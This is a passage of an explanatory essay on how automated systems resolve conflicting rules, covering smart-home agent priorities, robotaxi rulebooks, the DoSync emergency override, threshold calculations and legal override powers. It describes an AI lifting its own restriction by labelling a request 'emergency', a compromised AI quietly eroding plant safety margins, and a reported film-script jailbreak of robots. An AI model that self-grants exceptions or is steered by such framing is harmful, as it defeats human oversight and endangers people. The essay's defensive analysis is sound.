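Designers can also rank the AI agents that issue commands, instead of the rules. Rangila, Siriweera and colleagues (2026), in *S5-SHB Agent*, describe a smart home run by ten software agents, each with a priority between 0 and 1:

| Agent | Default priority |
|---|---|
| Safety (fire, gas and smoke) | 1.0 |
| Arbitration (settles conflicts) | 0.95 |
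| Health | 0.9 |
| Anomaly detection | 0.88 |
| Language (interprets residents' requests) | 0.85 |
| Security | 0.8 |
| Privacy | 0.7 |
| Energy | 0.6 |
| Climate | 0.5 |
| Maintenance | 0.4 |

If two agents send different commands to one device, the safety agent's command always wins. When the safety agent is not involved, a language model chooses between the commands using the sensor data, the residents' preferences and the agents' priorities. If the language model fails, the software scores each agent, with 60% of the score based on its past record and 40% on its priority. If scoring also fails, the software uses priority alone.

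In this design, the health agent would presumably ask to unlock the door for the paramedics at 03:00, and the security agent would ask to keep it locked. The safety agent is responsible for fire, gas and smoke, so it might not intervene, and the language model would decide. If the model were unavailable, the decision would depend on a score that combines each agent's priority and past record. The health agent's priority is 0.1 higher, which gives it a lead of only 0.04 in the combined score, so the security agent would win if its record score were more than about 0.07 higher. An agent's record score falls when it has often been in conflict with others, even if it was right each time.

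By default, the health agent would win at the final stage. But residents can adjust a slider between security and privacy, and one end of it raises the security agent's priority to 1.0, above the health agent's. The paper states that the safety and arbitration agents stay above every adjustable agent, but by its own numbers the security agent's priority can equal the safety agent's and exceed the arbitration agent's. The safety agent would still win any conflict, because its override doesn't depend on the priority values.

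The evaluation covers only part of this design. One test moved the sliders and confirmed that six agents' priorities never changed, which shows that the software applies the settings as intended. Another ran the agents in a simulated home with 16 devices, with and without seven faults such as smoke, a gas leak and an intrusion. The safety agent made 27 decisions without the faults and 50 with them. The health agent made 17 either way, but none of the faults was a fall.

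In ten further sessions, the software accepted all 3,916 decisions. It accepted a decision if it passed checks on matters such as permissions, digital signatures and conflicts, whether or not it helped anyone. Rangila and colleagues also report that arbitration resolved every conflict and preserved the safety agent's decisions. They don't report how many conflicts reached each stage, or whether the winning command was the better one. Those results are needed to show whether fixed priorities prevent deadlocks.

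The paper also highlights how quickly the home's tamper-evident log records an emergency, which takes 6.8 milliseconds according to the text and 15.2 according to a table. Both figures are negligible compared with the 20 seconds between the agents' decision cycles. Simple built-in rules respond to smoke, gas and flooding without waiting for the agents, but the response to a fall would have to wait for the next cycle.

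### A trivial breach of an important rule

A strict order lets the smallest breach of a high rule outweigh the worst breach of a lower one. In the third scene of Xiao and colleagues' tests, a hand-drawn trajectory had violation scores of 0.01 on clearance from moving vehicles and 0.025 on lane keeping. The controller's alternative scored zero on clearance, 0.028 on lane keeping and 0.742 on minimum speed. The alternative won because clearance ranks above the other two rules.

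That result is defensible. The scores measure different things, so 0.742 is not 74 times as bad as 0.01, and it is reasonable to drive slowly to keep clear of another vehicle. Ranking the robotaxi's line rule above its ambulance rule is harder to defend, because the car would not put a wheel even one centimetre over the line if the ambulance had to wait ten minutes.

A common fix is to set a threshold below which a breach scores zero. Censi and colleagues score clearance this way, as max(0, *C*₀ − *l*), where *l* is the distance to an obstacle and *C*₀ is the distance considered sufficient. If the line rule likewise scored the first half-metre as zero, staying put and shifting half a metre would both score 0, and moving fully aside would score 1. The ambulance rule would break the tie, so the car would shift half a metre and cut the delay from 40 seconds to 15.

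The threshold would also let the car cross by up to half a metre when there is no ambulance, perhaps for a slightly smoother ride. Designers can avoid this by splitting the rule in two, ranking a ban on crossing by more than half a metre above the ambulance rule and a ban on any crossing below it. The cutoff is still abrupt, so the car would not cross by 51 centimetres even if the ambulance needed that much room.

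Thresholds matter even more when outcomes are uncertain. Almost every manoeuvre carries some risk of a collision, so two options will rarely tie on the top rule. If staying put has a collision risk of one in a million and moving aside a risk of two in a million, a strict order keeps the car where it is, regardless of the effect on the ambulance. If any risk below one in 100,000 counts as zero, the two options tie and the car can follow the ambulance rule. The original rulebooks treat outcomes as known. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) address the uncertain case.

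### Rules that nobody has ranked

Incomparable rules can leave the planner unable to choose between several options. If the robotaxi's designers had ranked people first but left the ambulance and line rules incomparable, the rulebook would rule out the pavement but not rank the other three options. A car that waited for a ranking would stay put by default.

Censi and colleagues consider these gaps useful because they let manufacturers settle details that the authorities don't care about. In one of their examples, a car can either pass too close to an obstacle or cross the lane boundary, and the rulebook allows both. Developers then add priorities until the rulebook settles every choice. Here, the car passes close to the obstacle if lane keeping ranks higher and crosses the boundary if clearance does.

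Censi and colleagues prove that refining the order in this way never reverses a preference already in the rulebook. A national authority could therefore fix the important priorities and let each manufacturer fill in the rest. The proof does not rule out bad choices by the manufacturer, because either way of ranking the ambulance and the line would count as a valid refinement.

### An order that is wrong for the case

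An order fixed in advance may also be complete but wrong for the situation. Censi and colleagues show how the order changes the outcome of a crash that a car cannot avoid. Two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and roll towards the car, which is travelling at 9.5 m/s. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the planner swerves into the opposite lane, where the car has more distance to brake and hits the other vehicle more slowly. If the rulebook ranks avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault above avoiding other collisions, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving the wrong way, which reduces the company's liability but makes the impact harder.

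They argue that engineers should not choose such priorities alone. They put human safety first but consider the order of the other rule groups open to discussion, and they want public debate followed by national or global regulations that set the priorities concerning safety and liability. They estimate that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen ranked groups. A public debate could plausibly settle the order of a dozen groups, but not of all 19,900 possible pairs of rules.

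Even a well-debated ranking of rules may not suit every case. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, accepts that different scenarios may need different rankings. An ambulance on duty, for example, may put progress above the rules on road use and drive against traffic. A robotaxi could change its ranking when it detects a siren, but it would then depend on recognising the ambulance, and a false emergency would also change the ranking.

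Refinement cannot correct a wrong order, because it preserves every preference already in the rulebook, including the bad ones. Adding a missing rule is also difficult. According to Censi and colleagues, a new rule is generally certain to leave existing preferences intact only if it ranks below all the others. But a rule against delaying ambulances would never justify crossing a solid line if it ranked last. It has to rank higher to be useful, and the designers then need to recheck the decisions that the old order got right.

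## Exceptions and overrides for emergencies

A ranking determines in advance which rule takes priority when two conflict. An exception keeps that ranking but suspends one rule when a stated condition holds, as the defeaters in the care robot's instructions do. An override lets a person or an authorised mechanism lift a rule in a particular case, including one nobody foresaw. Either an exception or an override could open the door for the paramedics at 03:00, but it could also let in a burglar, so a designer has to decide who can trigger it and how sure they must be that the emergency is real.

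### The DoSync proposal

Giuliani's answer to the story of the locked door is DoSync, open-source software that sits between an AI system and the devices in a building. The AI system sends DoSync a goal, such as "ensure safety", and an urgency label, such as "info" or "emergency". DoSync works out which devices can serve the goal and draws up a plan. It then compares the plan with the owner's rules and returns one of four verdicts:

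| Verdict | Effect |
|---|---|
| Allow | The whole plan goes ahead |
| Block | The whole plan fails |
| Confirm | The plan waits for a person's approval |
| Modify | Some commands change or drop out, and the rest go ahead |

For instance, an AI system may infer at 02:00 that nobody is home and send a request to save energy. If the owner has excluded the hallway light from such requests, DoSync drops the command for that light but still turns off the others and adjusts the thermostat.

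The night rule in Giuliani's example blocks the unlock command for one named lock from midnight to 06:00, unless the urgency is "emergency". When the camera detects a fall, the AI system labels its request an emergency, which lifts the ban so the door can open. The plan still goes through the same check, so a rule without an emergency exception would presumably still apply.

The weakness of this design is that the caller chooses the urgency label. In the sample request on the project's page, the caller sets it in the same line as the goal, using an ordinary access key. The caller can be an AI system, such as the language model Claude, which triggers the emergency routine in the project's demonstration. The routine turns ten light bulbs up to full brightness and sends a text message. The AI system that the night rule restrains can therefore lift the rule by changing the label. If it mistakes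 a coat for a person on the floor, it will use the same label as it would for a real fall.

The label also covers emergencies that need opposite responses. Giuliani asks what should happen if an AI system reports an emergency at 03:00 because it has detected an intruder. The printed exception would lift the ban on unlocking in that case too, when keeping the door locked matters most. DoSync partly solves this by letting an owner specify which actions each device may take in an emergency. But if the owner excludes unlocking to keep burglars out, the system can't unlock the door for paramedics either.

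Other parts of DoSync are harder for the AI system to influence. A person needs an operator credential to release a plan that is waiting for approval, and the AI system never holds one. Designers could protect the emergency label in the same way, for instance by accepting it only from a fall detector with its own credential.

Nobody has yet published an independent test of whether the exception opens doors at the right times. The project's own test suite checks that the emergency override, the rules and the log work as specified, and Giuliani has announced that the IEEE CCNC 2027 conference accepted a paper on the design. DoSync's page warns that the software is not a certified safety system and must not be the sole or primary means of performing any function whose failure could injure or kill someone. The same page gives a fall response that unlocks the door as a good use of DoSync, which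 is compatible with the warning only if the paramedics have another way in.

### When an alarm justifies unlocking

A house can never detect an emergency with certainty, so the designer has to choose how much doubt to accept. The choice depends on L_open, the loss from unlocking the door needlessly, and L_block, the loss from blocking a rescue. Let *p* be the probability that the emergency is real, given everything the house has detected.

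Unlocking is a mistake only if there is no emergency, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × L_open. Keeping the door locked is a mistake only if there is one, so its expected loss is *p* × L_block. Unlocking is the better choice when

*p* × L_block > (1 − *p*) × L_open,

which rearranges to

*p* > L_open / (L_open + L_block).

The figures that follow are invented to illustrate the method. Suppose a needless unlocking does 1 unit of harm, averaged over the many nights when nobody tries the door and the rare night when somebody does. If a blocked rescue does 50 units, the house should unlock whenever the probability of a real emergency exceeds a threshold of 1/51, or about 2%, even if the alarm is very probably false.

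The next step is to estimate *p*. Suppose the resident falls on one night in 1,000, the camera detects 95% of falls, and it gives a false alarm on 1% of the nights without a fall. Over 1,000 nights it will raise an average of 0.95 real alarms and 9.99 false ones, so

*p* = 0.95 / (0.95 + 9.99) ≈ 0.087.

Only about 9% of alarms are real, even though the camera seems accurate, because nights without a fall are so much more common. That is still above the 2% threshold, so the house should unlock at every alarm. Over 1,000 nights, the loss is about 10 units from false alarms and 2.5 from falls the camera misses, or 12.5 in total, compared with 50 if the house never unlocks at night.

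The result holds under fairly large changes in the figures. Unlocking remains the better choice if a blocked rescue is more than about 10.5 times as bad as a needless unlocking, or if the camera gives false alarms on fewer than about 4.8% of nights. A cheap camera in a dark bedroom might exceed that rate, so an owner would need measurements from the actual room.

The formula also assumes that unlocking helps. If the paramedics carry tools that open the door in a minute, L_block is only the harm from a minute's delay, and the threshold rises. If the system has failed to call an ambulance, there is no reason to unlock.

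### A burglar who can fake a fall

So far, the false alarms have been accidents. Now suppose that on one night in 1,000 an intruder fakes a fall, perhaps by feeding a false image to the camera, and that opening the door to the intruder causes a loss of 100 units.

The probability that an alarm is real falls only from about 9% to 8%, but the average harm from a false alarm rises from 1 unit to 10, because one in 11 false alarms now lets in an intruder. This raises the threshold for unlocking to 10/(10 + 50), or about 17%. Because 8% is below this threshold, an alarm no longer justifies unlocking, although the camera is as accurate as before. In this example, unlocking stops being worthwhile once fakes occur more often than about one night in 2,700.

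The exception also affects how often people fake emergencies. Nobody has a reason to fake a fall if the door won't unlock in response. If burglars learn that a certain product opens the door after a fall, more of them will try, and any who can fake the alarm at will can get in whenever they want.

A second sensor can help. Suppose the house also has a wristband that detects 90% of falls and gives a false alarm on 1% of other nights, independently of the camera, and the door unlocks only if both report a fall. The table gives the expected loss over 1,000 nights, including missed falls:

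| Rule for the door at night | No intruder | Intruder can fake the camera alarm | Intruder can fake both alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never unlock | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Unlock on the camera alarm | 12.5 | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| Unlock if camera and wristband agree | 7.4 | 8.4 | 107.4 |

Requiring both sensors to agree raises the share of missed falls from 5% to 14.5%, but it almost eliminates accidental false alarms. When both sensors report a fall, it is real about 90% of the time.

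Most of this benefit depends on the sensors failing for different reasons. If half of the camera's false alarms also set off the wristband, for instance when the resident drops heavily into bed, the loss without an intruder rises from 7.4 to about 12.2, almost the same as with the camera alone. Two cameras of the same model would probably share even more errors. Also, if both sensors report through one hub, an intruder who controls it can fake both alarms.

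### Exceptions that are narrow and expire

Designers can also reduce the harm from a false alarm by limiting an exception's scope and duration. The exception in Giuliani's example applies to a single lock, but it has no time limit of its own, so a door that opens at 03:00 could stay unlocked until another rule or a person locks it again.

Suppose the loss of 1 unit above is for a door that stays unlocked for three hours, and the loss is proportional to time. If the door relocks itself after 10 minutes, L_open is 1/18 and the threshold drops from 2% to about 0.1%. The house can then unlock the door on much weaker evidence of a fall.

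The shorter an exception is, the more carefully it must be timed. If the ambulance takes 12 minutes and the door unlocks for 10 minutes from the alarm, the paramedics arrive to find it locked again. The door could instead unlock when they arrive and enter a one-time code from the emergency dispatcher. A burglar who faked a fall would then also need the code to get in. However, a rescue could stall if the code did not reach the crew.

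Time limits mainly reduce the risk from accidental alarms. They do less to stop an intruder who is already waiting outside, since 10 minutes is plenty of time to walk in.

### When nobody answers a confirmation request

An owner could use DoSync's "confirm" verdict to send the alarm to a relative or a monitoring centre before the door unlocks. DoSync lets the owner set a time limit for the answer, but the designer must also choose what happens when it runs out. DAM, a developer's guard layer for robots, follows the usual convention for automatic checks and treats a check that crashes or takes too long as a rejection. If the same default applied to requests for human confirmation, the door would stay locked whenever nobody answered in time.

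Suppose the relative answers 70% of requests in time and always judges correctly. The next table uses the camera alone and the same invented losses, and leaves out any harm from the wait itself:

| If nobody answers in time | No intruder | Intruder fakes a fall | Intruder also blocks the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door stays locked | 16.8 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Door unlocks | 5.5 | 35.5 | 105.5 |

Unlocking by default is better when there is no intruder, because rescuers can then reach residents whose relatives are asleep, but staying locked is better when there is one. Neither default suits every home, and a software company that chose one for all its customers would be making a decision about burglary as well as falls.

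The best default also depends on who receives the request. Silence from the resident is evidence of an emergency, while silence from a relative reveals nothing about the resident. Suppose a resident who has fallen answers 40% of the time, and one who has not fallen wakes up and answers 90% of the time. After silence, the probability of a real emergency rises from about 9% to 36%. The resident's silence should therefore count as a reason to unlock the house, unless nobody is home, because a careful burglar would wait until the house was empty.

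A request that takes two minutes does not delay the patient's care if the ambulance is eight minutes away. The Waymo cars that waited for remote assistance in San Francisco had no time to spare because they were already blocking the road.

### Fire exits and people trapped by robots

Building codes have dealt with a similar conflict for decades. Shops and hospitals may want exits that thieves or confused patients cannot slip through, but people must be able to escape a fire. US model codes allow certain buildings to use delayed-exit locks. Pushing on the door starts a countdown, typically 15 seconds, that cannot be cancelled. This gives staff time to reach the door, but it unlocks when the countdown ends whether or not they arrive. If the sprinklers or automatic fire detectors activate, or the lock loses power, the door unlocks at once.

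The fire alarm releases the exit lock directly, so this exception does not depend on an AI system recognising a fire. The designers also made the lock release when its circuit loses power, unlike the cooling valves at Fukushima, which closed when theirs did.

The solution only partly works for the door at 03:00. People escaping a fire are inside, while burglars are usually outside, so a handle that always works from the inside reduces security only slightly. Paramedics, however, are outside, as a burglar would be, so they need some proof of who they are or a manual release, such as a key in a coded box by the door. A mechanical key works even if the camera, the AI system and the hub all fail, but somebody can steal the code, and the crew must know the box exists.

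Industrial robots need a manual release because an arm that stops while pinning a worker against a table can continue to crush the worker. The international safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, therefore calls for a way to move the arm without drive power in an emergency. Colleagues can then push the arm aside, in some designs after releasing its brakes. A raised arm may drop when its brakes release, so anyone using the release needs to know this beforehand.

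A manual release lets someone who can see the situation decide, so it can handle emergencies the designers did not plan for, but only if that person can reach it and knows how to use it. The handwheels on Fukushima's inner valves were out of reach, and the officer at the Redwood City fire had no quick way into the driverless vehicle.

### Who may depart from a rule

Laws for ships, aircraft and automated vehicles specify who may break or lift a rule in an emergency. They differ in how much discretion they give the person at the scene.

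The international collision regulations of 1972 set out which vessels must give way. Rule 2(b), as published in the Irish Statute Book, requires crews to consider special circumstances that may make "a departure from these Rules necessary to avoid immediate danger". *COLREG* (2026), a current edition of the regulations, keeps this provision. Under Rule 2(a), the regulations do not excuse anyone who neglects a precaution required by good seamanship or by the circumstances. A captain who holds a lawful course into an avoidable collision therefore cannot rely on obedience alone as a defence. The equivalent for AI would be a robotaxi programmed to treat blocking an ambulance as a failure, even if every traffic rule allowed it to stay where it was.

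The power to depart from a rule is limited. Under Rule 17, when two vessels are crossing, one must normally keep its course and speed while the other gives way. Bozzi (2024) explains in *With Eyes Open into the Jaws of Death* that the vessel holding its course may break this duty only as a necessary and proportionate response to an immediate risk of collision. He also observes that exceptions undermine the predictability that rules are meant to provide. A ship that turns early to be safe may enter the path of the vessel that was about to give way. Robotaxis face the same problem because other drivers rely on them to follow the usual rules.

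US pilots have a broader power. Section 91.3 of the federal aviation regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, lets a pilot facing an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action deviate from any rule in that part of the regulations "to the extent required to meet that emergency". Nobody has to approve the deviation first, so a slow answer cannot stop the pilot from acting. The regulator may ask for a written report afterwards. The FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015) adds that a pilot who departs from an air traffic clearance must notify controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended one.

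German law gives a remote person a much narrower role. A driverless vehicle there needs a technical supervisor, whom the Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz) defines as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and authorise driving manoeuvres. The vehicle's registered keeper must also insure the supervisor's liability (Library of Congress, 2021). According to *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, 2024), the supervisor does not replace the driver and need not watch the vehicle constantly. Instead, the system must alert the supervisor when a manoeuvre needs authorisation or the driving function needs switching off.

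*Innovationspapier autonomes Fahren*, a paper by the law firm Rödl & Partner, explains that under the planned rules the supervisor may authorise or specify a manoeuvre or deactivate the vehicle, but the vehicle plans and carries out all the steering. An amendment in a Bundestag paper on the bill proposed letting occupants deactivate the vehicle too. Deactivation helps if the vehicle is about to do something dangerous, but a vehicle blocking an ambulance has to move, so somebody must authorise a manoeuvre.

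| | Ship's crew | US pilot in command | German technical supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the person is | On board | On board | May be in a control centre |
| What starts the decision | Immediate danger | Emergency that needs immediate action | Usually an alert from the vehicle |
| What the person may do | Depart from the rules as far as necessary | Deviate from the rules as far as necessary | Authorise or specify a manoeuvre, or deactivate the vehicle |
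| Main weakness for emergencies | Other vessels may not expect the departure | Interlocks may still prevent the action | The vehicle may not recognise that it needs help |

California's rules on emergency calls and geofencing reduce the German weakness somewhat, because officials on the scene can start the process even if the vehicle has detected nothing.

Legal authority to override a rule may also be useless if the controls don't allow it. The captain who landed on the Hudson could lawfully deviate from the flight rules, but the damping term in his aircraft's software did not respond to the sidestick. Designers who want a person to have the final decision have to provide a control that carries it out.

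The powers at sea and in the air also suggest that a machine's exception could require the danger to be immediate and the departure from the rule to go no further than necessary. At 03:00, the system would open the front door while the paramedics enter, and leave the back door and the alarm system alone. DoSync's night-rule exception tests neither condition, since it checks only whether the request contains the word "emergency".

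Software logs can serve as a counterpart to the pilot's written report. DoSync gives each log entry a code calculated from its contents and includes that code in the next entry, so if anyone alters an old entry, the codes no longer match. It records refusals with their reasons. It also distinguishes cases where a device reported success but a sensor reading contradicted it from cases where nobody could check the device, so the log could reveal that a bolt jammed after the unlock command.

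Giuliani's sample log entry contains the goal, the urgency and the number of actions, but not the evidence behind the emergency label. An investigator would also need the camera's reading, its estimated probability of a fall and the identity of the caller. Even a complete log only helps afterwards. The report may deter a pilot from misusing emergency powers, but a log is less likely to deter a burglar who gives no name.

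### The case for limits that the AI cannot lift

Process safety, the engineering discipline that prevents fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants, has long kept protective systems separate from the controls they protect against. Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, applies this principle to AI. He accepts that AI may help run a plant if people can monitor and overrule it. But he would not let it alter shutdown logic or trip settings, the thresholds at which a plant shuts down automatically. He also says it should have no way to suppress a safety function or bypass a safeguard.

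Like Kim and colleagues, Koelemij wants protection that still works when the AI is wrong, but he also considers sabotage. A compromised AI system could appear to work normally while making small changes, each plausible by itself, that together use up the plant's safety margin. If it also controlled an emergency exception, it could use up that margin faster. Koelemij is a consultant, and his essay contains no measurements. But the principle that a controller should not be its own last line of protection is well established, and the Therac-25 overdoses show what can happen when designers abandon it.

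Plants sometimes bypass safety functions, for instance to test a sensor without shutting down production. They usually require written authorisation, a time limit and a substitute precaution while the function is off. Only a person can grant this narrow exception, not the automation.

Emergency exceptions need particular caution in robots run by language models, because people may be able to trick these robots with false context. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes tests in which Barez and his colleagues manipulated several robots with text alone. The robots rejected openly malicious commands such as "hit that person", but obeyed when the researchers presented a request as dialogue for a film script. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as places to put an explosive device. Someone could presumably invent an emergency to manipulate a robot in the same way. Barez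 wants protection that does not depend on the AI being right, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake.

These arguments are strong reasons not to let an AI system decide for itself that a situation is an emergency, but much weaker reasons to reject exceptions that something else controls. The fire alarm that opens an exit is simple, separate from any AI system and easy to test, so it meets most of Koelemij's conditions even though its purpose is to lift a restriction. A dispatcher's code for the front door could meet them too, if the lock checked the code without going through the AI system.

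The threshold formula helps identify which limits should have no exception under the AI system's control. At a chemical plant, wrongly suppressing a shutdown could cause an explosion, while an unnecessary shutdown mostly loses production. If the first loss is 50 times the second, the AI system would have to be more than 98% certain that the shutdown was a mistake, and that much certainty is hard to justify when an attacker may be feeding it false data. The calculation changes if shutting down is itself dangerous, as shutting down the condenser was at Fukushima. An exception may then be necessary, but the operators or a separate protective circuit could control it.

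A fixed zone around people would stop a household robot's arm from striking someone's face, but also from pulling a heavy shelf off a trapped person. Striking someone and leaving someone trapped may be similarly harmful. If they are equally bad, the arm should enter the zone only when the chance of a real emergency is above 50%. An alarm that is real only 9% of the time falls far below that threshold, so the arm should stay out and the robot should call for help. A rescuer could then use a manual release to move the arm, or give the robot permission to lift the shelf under supervision.
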